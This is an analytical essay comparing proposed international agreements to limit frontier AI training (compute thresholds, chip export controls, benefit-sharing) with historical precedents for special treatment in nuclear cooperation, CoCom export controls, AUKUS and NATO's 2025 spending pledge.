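Neither text limits how powerful an AI system can become. Researchers have proposed agreements that would, and these agreements generally offer states something in return for accepting the limits.

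*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) set out an early version of this bargain, in which member states regulate frontier AI and share in its benefits, while non-members lose access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) would make chip imports depend on certified regulation and would add a joint AI project for the United States and its allies. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction.

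The proposals measure large training runs in *FLOP*, the total number of calculations used to train a model, while TPP measures a chip's speed.

| | O'Keefe | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Member states negotiate standards and write them into national law | National regulators, harmonised by an International AI Agency | A council that starts with the United States and China |
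| Who may train large models | Developers in member states that meet the standards | Approved developers, with a US-led allied project as a later option | Nobody above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| What other states receive | A choice of benefits, such as model access or cash | Advanced chips, if the agency certifies their regulation | Possibly security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| What is exempt | Models without dangerous capabilities | Training runs below a threshold, initially 10²⁶ FLOP | Current safe applications, and training below 10²² FLOP |
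| What happens to outsiders | Export controls on chips, cloud computing and risky models | No imports of advanced chips | Export controls, sanctions and, if needed, disruption of dangerous projects |

### Equal duties and unequal power in Chips for Peace

O'Keefe named his proposal after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. He intended the benefits to compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the controls on outsiders to stop countries from attracting AI companies with laxer rules. Most states willing to accept the terms could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies.

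Every member would formally have the same duty to regulate. But the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe account for more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, so they could enforce the rules against others much more easily than others could against them. The group could expel Brazil for breaking the rules and cut off its chips, but expelling the United States would also drive out Nvidia and most of the largest cloud companies. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but does not specify how those procedures would be designed.

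He also describes how unwritten exemptions could develop. Governments may build their own frontier systems for national security, and may find it harder to restrain their own agencies than private companies. They may also be lenient with a leading domestic company. In either case, a powerful member could formally keep its promise while applying it weakly where it mattered most. The Council of Europe's negotiators dealt with the same problem by excluding security and defence from the start.

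### Certificates and an allied project

Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that it regulated frontier AI properly. Any state that met this standard could qualify, whereas the Diffusion Rule used a named list of countries. Poland, for example, would know what it had to do to qualify. The United Arab Emirates could not have obtained a certificate through the defence partnership and investment pledge that helped it.

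The supplier states would have to give up a good deal of discretion. Washington could no longer ask a certified country to invest in American data centres in return for chips, or refuse it chips over an unrelated dispute. Belfield expected the agreement to grow out of existing export controls, but American officials like those controls partly because Washington can apply them as it chooses.

Belfield's starting point has also weakened. He wanted to build on an executive order by President Biden, in force when he wrote in September 2024, that required American developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The agency might now hesitate to certify the United States, which designs most of the chips. A refusal could in principle matter even to the United States, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's leading chips in Taiwan, but it is hard to imagine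 Taiwan withholding them.

Belfield's allied project would be more exclusive. The United States and its allies would work with private companies to train frontier models together at highly secure sites. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to technology companies or one government. He would begin with a pilot, expand it gradually, bring in the remaining projects, and seek agreements with adversaries last. China would then have to negotiate with a project that already had the money, the chips and probably the best models.

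A certified country outside the alliance could still buy chips, but it might never be able to train a frontier model with them. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a single training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would take tens of millions of H100-class chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Most governments would value a place in the allied project far more than the right to import chips, and the American government would have the most influence over who joined.

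### The American and Chinese role in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft goes further than the other two in limiting AI and in formally favouring particular states. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Governments would locate existing AI chips, gather them into monitored sites and track new ones. They would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

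An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The thresholds therefore correspond to:

10²² ÷ (8 × 4.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about a month on eight chips

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 million seconds, or about 23 days on 1,000 chips

One ordinary server could reach the level that requires approval. A thousand chips could reach the banned level in under a month, and the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import more than that each year without a licence.

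The United States and China would accept the ban themselves, but they would have several powers that other members would not:

- They would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. States with significant power or specific leverage over AI development might join the council later.
- They would control most changes to the agreement at first, because Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible to have to approve changes.
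- The agreement would give special support to their own efforts to check compliance, in addition to the coalition's shared monitoring.

Scher and colleagues justify this mainly as a reflection of who has power over AI. They are right that the agreement could not work without both countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. But they also estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country could catch up within a couple of years. The two powers therefore need other countries to comply, so their importance does not by itself explain why they should govern alone. By the paper's own test of leverage, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have good claims to a seat, because the coalition could not track new chips without the companies that make the chips or the machinery used to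 produce them.

Another reason is speed. Better algorithms can make a training run of the same size more dangerous, so the council may have to lower its thresholds quickly. Two governments can meet sooner than 150, but if they have equal votes, either could block a change. They could also agree to relax a rule in a way that suited both, and states outside the council could not stop them. A larger council that needed only a majority might be slower to meet but harder for one country to obstruct.

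The case for separate verification is stronger. Neither leading power would stop its most valuable AI projects on an international official's assurance that the other had stopped. Each would want its own evidence, and both have large intelligence services that could help collect it. But India and France have the same reason to distrust such assurances, and fewer means of checking them. They would benefit somewhat from the rivalry, because each leading power would want to expose the other's cheating, but much less if both cheated and kept quiet about it.

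### When an equal limit favours those above it

A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would affect countries unequally because some already have models above that limit. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, an American model from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit. The MIRI draft would preserve access to current AI applications that are safe, so American companies could probably keep running models larger than any a newcomer would be allowed to train.

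If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a newcomer at the limit would take four to five years to match GPT-4, since four halvings reduce the computing needed by a factor of 16 and five by a factor of 32. Matching the models of 2026 would take longer. The draft's restrictions on research into better algorithms would slow the newcomer further, and might stop it altogether.

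Even so, the leading countries might not benefit overall. They would give up the next generation of models, on which their companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement. Countries with no prospect of training a large model would lose little at first. Countries just below the limit would get the worst terms. A country whose developers were about to pass 10²⁴ FLOP for the first time would have to stop, and it would have no model above the limit to keep.

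Belfield's 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would trigger risk assessments and tests rather than a ban, so it would burden only the largest developers. He expects the threshold to rise over time. A high threshold for scrutiny favours countries that are catching up, while a low threshold for a ban favours countries that already have models above it.

The proposals differ widely on where to set such a limit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggestions from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest the lowest limit and would have the parties review it at least once a year. Other researchers would review thresholds as often as every couple of months, because each gain in efficiency loosens a fixed limit.

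Some of these proposals make a large exception to their own limit for an international laboratory. The treaty that Tolga Bilge proposes would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The laboratory could therefore use up to 250 times as much computing as any national developer, just enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.

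All the members would share this exception, so it looks fairer than a privilege for two states. But somebody has to host the laboratory, staff it and decide who uses its models first. If most of the qualified researchers were American and the machines were in the United States, the United States might gain nearly as much as it would from an exemption of its own. Members could reduce this advantage by agreeing in advance who gets access, much as the LUMI partners did for computing time.

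### What other states could receive

A government far from the frontier gives up little by promising not to build a frontier model, but its signature is still useful because it could otherwise host a data centre for a company trying to escape the rules. If it has to monitor its chips and regulate its companies, it will want something in return. Scher and colleagues propose offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions available if that is not enough. Belfield proposes an international agency that would promote research, access and benefit-sharing as well as carry out inspections.

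O'Keefe's proposal is the most detailed. It would require states that stand to gain most from frontier AI to contribute to programmes for those that would otherwise gain little, especially in the Global South. Recipients would take the lead in deciding what they needed, and each could choose a different combination. He lists five possibilities, which differ in how much a government would keep if the supplier later withdrew.

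| Benefit | What the state could do with it | What it keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper access to a frontier model | Use the model in clinics or schools | Nothing, once the supplier closes its accounts |
| Help adapting a model | Make it work in local languages | Data and expertise, but perhaps not the model |
| Reserved computing to run models | Serve its own users at busy times | Little if the machines are abroad, more if they are at home |
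| Training and institutions | Regulate AI and build its own applications | Almost everything |
| Cash | Pay for whatever it needs most | Money already paid |

O'Keefe warns that a badly designed programme could destabilise the agreement, because a country that received chips and model files could leave and keep them. He therefore wants benefits that help recipients without letting them gain from breaking the rules afterwards. Access through a supplier's own servers limits that gain best, because the supplier can end it immediately.

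But model access is also the benefit that recipients have most reason to distrust, since the American order of June 2026 cut off even close allies. Kenya's health ministry would take a serious risk by building its clinics around a model that Washington could withdraw for reasons unrelated to Kenya. It might reasonably prefer trained staff or cash, even if model access was nominally worth more.

The agreement could reduce that risk by limiting when suppliers may cut off a member. For instance, it could require an independent finding that the member had broken the rules and, except in emergencies, advance notice. Suppliers would find those terms harder to accept than a larger budget for benefits, because they could no longer withdraw access whenever they chose.

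Recipients' bargaining power also depends on what other offers they have. O'Keefe expects China to offer technological aid with fewer conditions, and acknowledges that many in the Global South feel the nuclear agency's benefit programmes fell short of their promises. A country that can download a capable Chinese model for free will not accept inspections in exchange for a small discount on an American one. In the MIRI draft, China would be on the same side as the United States, which would leave poorer countries with fewer competing offers.

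## Special terms in alliances and nuclear cooperation

Belfield took the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as one model for his AI proposal. The treaty, in force since 1970, openly divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The fixed date means no other country can ever qualify. These five may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material, and in return the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, but almost every other country did, so unequal terms don't by themselves keep states out of an agreement. Most special terms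 in security cooperation instead arise when one state asks for an exception to a rule that its partners meant for everyone.

### Britain and American nuclear secrets

In August 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped American officials from sharing nuclear-weapon information with any foreign country. It made no exception for Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed during the war that the two countries would keep cooperating afterwards, but most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement when they voted.

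Over the next twelve years, British governments kept asking for the cooperation to be restored, and regained it a little at a time. Under a January 1948 arrangement, American officials shared information on a few topics other than weapon design. In return, Britain gave up its wartime right to be asked before the United States used an atomic bomb, along with much of its share of uranium from the Belgian Congo. Two years later Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime British team who had passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, and talks on a closer partnership collapsed. In 1954 Congress let officials tell allies about the size, weight and effects of American weapons. This information helped allied air forces plan to carry those weapons, though it did not help allies design their own.

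By 1958 Britain had much more to offer. It had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, so its designers could give the Americans useful ideas as well as receive them. It had also agreed to host American missiles. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 made both governments keen to pool their science. Later that month, President Eisenhower promised Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law.

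On 2 July 1958, Congress changed the law to let the president share weapon-design information with an ally that contributed materially to the common defence and had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The congressional committee responsible explained that an ally needed its own laboratories, weapons factories and test site, and that theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions would not be enough. An ally therefore had to learn to build bombs on its own before it could get American help. Congress set this condition because it did not want to create new nuclear powers.

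The amended law did not name Britain, but no other ally could meet its two tests. Britain and the United States signed their agreement the next day, and the preamble, in the UK Government's *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* (1958), states that both had made substantial progress. When he approved the agreement, Eisenhower noted that Britain met both tests and that the cooperation would improve American as well as British capabilities. A further agreement in 1959 let Britain buy components from the United States. According to Hansard's *Atomic Energy Anglo American Agreement*, Macmillan told Parliament that this further agreement could take effect only after lying before Congress for sixty days.

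Within a year of the British agreement, the United States signed narrower ones with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey. France wanted the same terms as Britain, but its agreement covered only enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. France did not test a bomb until February 1960, so in 1958 it did not meet the progress requirement. American officials also distrusted French security, partly because of Communist influence among French scientists.

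An ally had to meet the published condition to get American nuclear help, but meeting it was not enough. France's nuclear test weakened the legal obstacle, but Washington still refused to help. The Kennedy administration opposed separate national nuclear forces in Europe, and President Charles de Gaulle would not put France's under NATO command. In December 1962 Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles and offered them to France on similar terms. De Gaulle turned the offer down. France had no warhead or submarine to suit the missile, and he wanted a force that did not depend on any other country.

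The favour shown to Britain did not prompt France to build a bomb. The French government ordered preparations for a test in April 1958, three months before Congress changed the law, and the research was already several years old. It is harder to judge whether that favour contributed to France's departure from NATO's military command in 1966. In September 1958 de Gaulle asked for an equal place with the United States and Britain in directing Western strategy, and he resented their nuclear partnership. But he also objected to any foreign command over French forces, and he would probably have done so even if Britain had received nothing.

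The effect on Britain is easier to see because it has bought American submarine missiles ever since and its navy now depends on them. The agreement is still in force. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* gives its text with amendments up to July 2024, when the two governments removed the expiry date from the part on transfers of material and equipment. Until then they had renewed that part about every ten years.

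### CoCom and the stricter list for China

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in Paris in 1950. The United States, most of its NATO allies and later Japan used it to agree on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. *Technology and East-West Trade*, a 1979 report by a research agency of the US Congress, calls CoCom an informal organisation and traces it to talks between the United States, Britain and France (in the chapter *Multilateral Export Control Policy*). No treaty bound the members, and each government applied the lists through its own law.

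A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item could ask the other members for an exception. It described the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and the other members consulted their own experts. One objection could block the sale, but a member might withdraw its objection if the seller reduced the quantity or offered a less capable machine. The committee could not punish a government that went ahead anyway, so the system relied on members caring about one another's reactions.

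In May 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that the details of the exceptions procedures were confidential (Hansard, *Exports to Soviet Bloc*). A company whose application failed could not check whether a competitor abroad had received an exception for the same product.

In the 1950s Britain and Japan pressed hardest for exceptions, mainly for sales to China. By the late 1970s the United States, which had pushed for strict lists in the first place, was asking for the most. In some of those years members made more than a thousand requests, many of them for computers, and refused few. The US government had the most computer sales to ask about because American companies led the world in computers. But its allies could still point out that it was urging restraint while its own companies sold. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington persuaded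 the other members to stop approving exceptions for the Soviet Union.

Britain's dispute with the committee concerned China. During the Korean War the members had adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. Officials called the gap the "China differential". In 1954 the members shortened the Soviet list, which made the gap much larger, Kalijarvi told the secretary of state in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)* (1957). A British company could then sell some goods to Moscow but not to Beijing, although nothing prevented Moscow from passing them on to Beijing.

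In December 1955 the US National Security Council discussed a British decision to reduce the China controls unilaterally (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957*). Britain did not carry out the full change for another year and a half and used exceptions in the meantime. In January 1957 Lloyd said that any relaxation needed consultation with allies, "not all of whom share our views", but that the exceptions procedure gave Britain "some latitude" (Hansard, 1957). In April a trade minister, Derek Walker-Smith, said that officials issued exceptional licences fairly freely for items that had never been on the Soviet list, and very rarely for anything else. He confirmed that the government had not published a list of the goods affected (Hansard, 1957).

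The United States wanted something in return for supporting Japan's requests for exceptions. *Summary Report and Recommendations*, an internal American review of the China differential, describes Japan asking for support on eleven items, especially wooden fishing boats and spare parts for vehicles. American officials had authorised the secretary of state to back the request for fishing boats, but he was to tell the Japanese when it would bring the United States "the best return". The support also depended on quantities and a "quid pro quo". According to the same review, abolishing the differential altogether would raise the exports of non-communist countries only very slightly, so American officials were bargaining over goods that they considered of little commercial importance.

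Talks among the members failed, and on 30 May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the Soviet list to China too. This went further than an exception, because Britain had stopped following part of the common rule. It also made most of the old exceptions unnecessary. The items Britain had been licensing for China were mostly ones the Soviet list had never covered, and for goods it did cover there was "no comparable procedure", a minister said that July in Hansard's *Trade with Russia and China*.

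Japan, West Germany, France and most of the other members aligned their lists within months. Britain's move probably led them to act sooner, since their exporters would otherwise have lost sales to British firms, but Japan's earlier requests show that it did not give them the idea. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles later reminded the National Security Council of the bitterness the fight had caused.

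There is also little evidence that the exceptions destroyed the China list. The 1954 review did more damage, because it left members defending a difference they could no longer explain. The exceptions may even have prolonged the list a little by letting Britain trade with China while formally following the rule. CoCom itself lasted until 1994.

### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets common guidelines for their sales. From 1992 the guidelines required *full-scope safeguards*, meaning that a buyer outside the five nuclear-weapon states had to accept IAEA inspection and accounting for all its nuclear material, including material it had produced itself. India would not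 open its weapons programme to inspectors, so it could not qualify.

The United States made the request on India's behalf. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had agreed in 2005 to resume civilian nuclear trade. Bush wanted India as a partner in counterbalancing China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. But trade could not resume until Congress and the suppliers' group both agreed to an exception.

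India offered a list of commitments, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) sets out:

- It would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards.
- It would accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.
- It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, to countries that lacked it.
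- It would control its nuclear exports under national law and follow the group's own guidelines.
- It would continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and support negotiations on a treaty to end production of bomb material.

Some of this was new, but India had already stopped testing in 1998. It also chose which facilities to call civilian. It classified 14 of its 22 reactors, including those under construction, as civilian and kept the other eight outside safeguards, where they could produce plutonium for weapons.

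The group decides by consensus, so any of its 45 governments could have blocked the waiver. A meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted stricter conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again. When the group met again in September, India was still seeking an exception that no other country had. Its foreign minister tried to reassure the six countries by repeating India's commitment to the "non-discriminatory" elimination of nuclear weapons (Mukherjee, *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, 2008).

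The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that the members adopted the waiver by consensus on 6 September. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on the six governments.

The waiver sets aside three paragraphs of the guidelines for India alone, allowing but not requiring members to supply its safeguarded civilian programme. Members must tell one another about the transfers they approve, and the final text doesn't directly mention a future Indian nuclear test, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008). However, the members wrote that they were acting on the basis of India's commitments, which include the halt to testing. A government could cite that sentence to justify stopping its trade after a test, but it could also defend continuing, because nothing in the text ends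 the waiver automatically.

Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions" that would do harm for decades. WILPF said it broke the rules of the NPT. That claim is open to dispute, because the treaty's text requires safeguards on the items a supplier sends, and the demand for safeguards on everything else came later. A more practical objection was that India had little uranium of its own, so importing fuel for its power stations would let it use more of the domestic supply for bombs. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, saw the decision as recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" and the end of its nuclear isolation.

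Pakistan wanted the same treatment. It had received waivers under American aid law, but the United States would not sponsor one in the suppliers' group. Pakistan's proliferation record was much worse than India's, since the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

China then agreed to build Pakistan two more power reactors at Chashma, where it had already supplied one and was building a second. It had joined the suppliers' group in 2004 but did not ask for a waiver, arguing that an agreement made before it joined covered the new reactors. The United States and others objected that China had not mentioned the new reactors when it joined, but the group acts by consensus, so China could block any condemnation of the sale. The reactors began producing electricity in 2016 and 2017, and China went on to build two larger ones near Karachi.

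China's reactor sales to Pakistan began before India's waiver. China had signed the contract for the first Chashma reactor in the early 1990s, and it based its legal argument on its own earlier promises to Pakistan. The waiver probably weakened resistance to the sales. Governments that had just agreed to supply one nuclear-armed country outside the NPT could not easily object to supplying another, and Pakistani officials made that comparison openly. No published record shows that China would have held back without the waiver.

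After the suppliers' group made an exception for India alone in 2008, India bought uranium from several countries. But American companies built no reactors there in the following decade, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. India applied to join the group itself in 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. China insisted on criteria that would apply equally to every country outside the NPT, to prevent a second exception for India alone.

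### Submarine fuel and arms exports under AUKUS

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, under which Australia would get nuclear-powered submarines. British and American naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Australia is a non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT, so the IAEA normally has to account for all its nuclear material. But inspectors cannot check the fuel in a submarine on patrol without learning where it is, and the reactor's design is also secret.

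Australia did not need a new exception, because there was already one in the standard safeguards agreement that the IAEA has used since the early 1970s. Paragraph 14 of that agreement lets a state take material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than weapons, such as propulsion. The state has to follow several steps:

1. It tells the IAEA what it plans and confirms that the material will not go into weapons.
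2. It agrees an arrangement with the agency on when safeguards will stop and restart.
3. It keeps the agency informed of how much unsafeguarded material it holds and what it consists of.
4. It returns the material to safeguards once the military use ends.

Any non-nuclear-weapon state with a standard safeguards agreement can use paragraph 14, but none had done so before AUKUS. The first arrangement would therefore probably guide later ones, and Australia made promises that paragraph 14 does not require. It would receive the reactors as sealed units, and it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the submarines. Australia also agreed to pay about $3 billion to expand American submarine production. The payment was unrelated to safeguards, but it helped address complaints that the US Navy was itself short of submarines.

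China objected that sending weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state would break the NPT, and pressed for all IAEA members to discuss the matter. In 2022 Brazil asked the agency to negotiate an arrangement for its own nuclear submarine. In October 2025 President Trump approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines.

Brazil has been working on naval nuclear propulsion since the 1970s, and South Korean governments had wanted nuclear-powered submarines for years before AUKUS. South Korea was also promising to invest $350 billion in the United States around the time Trump approved its request, which may well have mattered more than Australia's example. Still, AUKUS removed one reason to refuse such requests, since the United States could no longer say that it shared naval reactor technology only with Britain.

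The second AUKUS exception concerns conventional weapons and military technology. American companies normally need a State Department licence to export defence goods or technical data, even to a close ally. Australia and Britain had complained for years about the delays. They had signed treaties with the United States in 2007 to speed up the trade, but these were little used.

In the defence authorisation act for 2024, Congress told the State Department to give Australia and Britain an exemption under the US arms export rules (ITAR) if each had export controls comparable to the American ones and gave the United States a comparable exemption in return (Crowell, *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption*). Australia changed its law to meet these conditions. It created new offences for giving controlled military technology to foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia,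 and exempted most transfers to Americans and Britons from the permit rules.

The State Department found on 15 August 2024 that Australia and Britain qualified for the exemption, and five days later it published the exemption in the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). Approved companies and agencies in the United States, Australia and Britain can exchange most defence goods and data without a licence, but technologies on an excluded list still need one. Sidley's *US State Department Publishes DDTC Rule* (2024) reports that Congress called for faster licensing for some of the exports that still need a licence, which would also cover Canada. The Commerce Department had already eased its own controls for Australia and Britain in April. After reading public comments, the State Department made the exemption final, with changes.

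The law names the countries that may qualify under the two conditions, so Japan would need a new act of Congress even if it copied Australia's controls exactly. The exemption covers only goods, services and technical data, so Sofi's proposal to give AUKUS governments time on American supercomputers for military AI would need separate terms.

Cause and effect are unusually clear here because Congress set a condition and Australia rewrote its export law within months to meet it. The change also burdens Australian researchers, who now need permits to share certain work with colleagues from countries outside the arrangement. The exemption did not lead to a series of similar grants in its first year, but this is weak evidence against a precedent effect because any other ally would have had to persuade Congress first.

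### Spain and NATO's 5% pledge

NATO's 32 members agreed in June 2025 to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025) divides the total into at least 3.5% for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5% for related needs, such as protecting networks and infrastructure. Members must submit annual plans showing how they will reach the 3.5%, but they face no penalty for falling short. They will review the spending path in 2029.

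Shortly before the summit, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, wrote to NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, asking for "a more flexible formula" that would exclude Spain from the 5% target, according to González, a Spanish journalist. Sánchez also claimed that NATO had made such exceptions for other allies. He called the target unreasonable and "counterproductive", DW reported.

In return, he offered to meet Spain's *capability targets*, the forces and equipment that NATO asks each member to provide. He said Spain could do this for 2.1% of GDP, "nothing more, nothing less" (Fortune, 2025). He had some leverage, because NATO needed every member's consent to the declaration and Trump was about to arrive to see it adopted.

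Sánchez and Rutte settled the matter in letters dated 22 June. Sánchez wrote that the summit agreement would give Spain "flexibility" in how it met the capability targets. He then published Rutte's reply as proof of an exemption, but NATO diplomats denied there was one, according to AFP's *Spain publishes NATO letter to back spending exemption claim* (2025). Rutte said the next day that NATO had no opt-outs and that Spain would find it needed to spend 3.5%.

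The declaration does not mention Spain. The text reads "Allies commit" to the 5%, where an earlier draft reportedly read "we commit", and Spain agreed to the final wording. A year later, accounts of Spain's position still differed. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) describes Spain as exempt by agreement with NATO, whereas Business Standard's *Nato Chief Mark Rutte asks allies for credible defence spending plans* (2026) reports that Spain endorsed the goal but thought it could meet NATO's needs for less. Spain has its own interpretation of a shared promise, and no court or committee can rule on whether it is right.

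Spain spent about €35.4 billion on defence in 2026, or 2% of GDP. The other amounts in the table are the listed percentages of the same GDP.

| Share of GDP | Euros a year | Who proposed or agreed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 37.2 billion | Sánchez, as enough to meet the capability targets |
| 2.3–2.4% | 40.7–42.5 billion | Alberto Núñez Feijóo, leader of the People's Party, in November 2026 |
| 3.5% | 62.0 billion | NATO, for core defence by 2035 |
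| 5% | 88.5 billion | NATO, including related spending |

Trump responded by threatening Spain with tariffs in June 2025, and in October he suggested expelling it from NATO. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, also claimed the right to decide his country's pace.

Spain defended its position before the Ankara summit in July 2026. The Spanish government's *Spain in NATO* (2026) reports that defence spending had more than tripled since 2018 and that NATO's technical assessment put Spain above the average of European allies and Canada on capability targets. It also estimates that reaching 5% could cost more than €780 billion over a decade. The government is arguing its own case, and an above-average score on current targets does not prove that 2.1% will pay for the 2035 targets. At the summit, Trump first attacked Spain and later declared that it had met NATO's demands, according to El Español's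 *La OTAN presume ante Trump de inversión militar récord* (2026).

Allies have not generally backed away from higher defence spending since Spain got its exception. European allies and Canada raised core defence spending by nearly 20% in 2025, and NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expected five members to reach 3.5% of GDP in 2026. Estonia's prime minister put his country's core spending at 5.4%, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026). But Estonia borders Russia and is unlikely to spend less because of Spain's exception. Countries with less fear of Russia and tighter budgets would be a better test of the exception's effect.

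Italy is one of them, and it has no exception. It reported core spending of 2.1% of GDP in 2026, the same share that Sánchez had claimed was enough, and another 0.7% on related security, according to UA.News' *Italy reports spending 2.8% of GDP on defense and security*. Nothing suggests that Italy was copying Spain. ICDS attributes the slow progress in Italy, France and Britain mostly to money. So far, Italy, which accepted the whole pledge, is spending almost the same share as Spain, which rejected most of it, but Italy has promised to spend more later.

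Allies that spend more on defence may also be harmed when others spend less. CSIS reports that in June 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said American "annual NATO dues" would depend on other countries meeting their targets. He also announced a six-month review of US forces in Europe. He criticised several members, so Spain's position was at most one of the reasons for these announcements.

Sánchez lost the election of 29 November 2026. PBS News' *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Pedro Sánchez* (2026) reports that Feijóo will become prime minister if his People's Party and the far-right Vox can agree on a coalition. A senior State Department official hopes the next government will move defence spending towards 5%, according to Euronews' *EE.UU. mira a Feijóo y espera avances en el gasto de Defensa* (2026).

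That may be optimistic. Defence24's *Spain after Sánchez* points out that neither party's manifesto commits to 5%, and Feijóo made even his figure of 2.3–2.4% depend on public finances. At 2.4% of 2026 GDP, Spain would still spend about €19.5 billion a year less than the core target requires. If the new government serves a full term, it will have to defend that gap at the 2029 review.

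## Special terms in aid programmes

The US government could criticise Spain's defence budget but did not fund it. A government that gives aid has more direct leverage over the recipient because it can stop the money. It normally sets rules on which countries are eligible, what they must do to keep receiving aid, and what they may buy with it. For example, recipients of American military grants normally spend them with American suppliers, and US law bars most aid to countries that import uranium-enrichment equipment without accepting full international inspection.

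A recipient can get better terms if the donor's legislature writes them into law, an official waives a rule, or officials apply a rule loosely. The donor can usually withdraw these terms at the next budget, but doing so is often difficult because by then it may need the recipient's airfields, or its own arms makers may be halfway through an order.

### Britain and the Marshall Plan

In June 1947 the US secretary of state, George Marshall, offered to help pay for Europe's recovery if European governments drew up a joint plan. No country was to get money based on its own plan alone. At a State Department meeting before the offer, officials had discussed making aid depend on evidence that the Europeans were planning together, perhaps towards an economic federation within three or four years.

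Britain wanted to help run the programme. William Clayton, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, met British ministers in London from 24 June. The State Department's *The genesis of a European Recovery Program (June–September)* includes an American embassy official's minutes of the talks. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin argued that Britain, which could draw on the empire's stocks of rubber and wool, should be America's partner in reviving Europe. If Britain joined as just another recipient and contributed nothing, he said, it would sacrifice the "little bit of dignity we have left".

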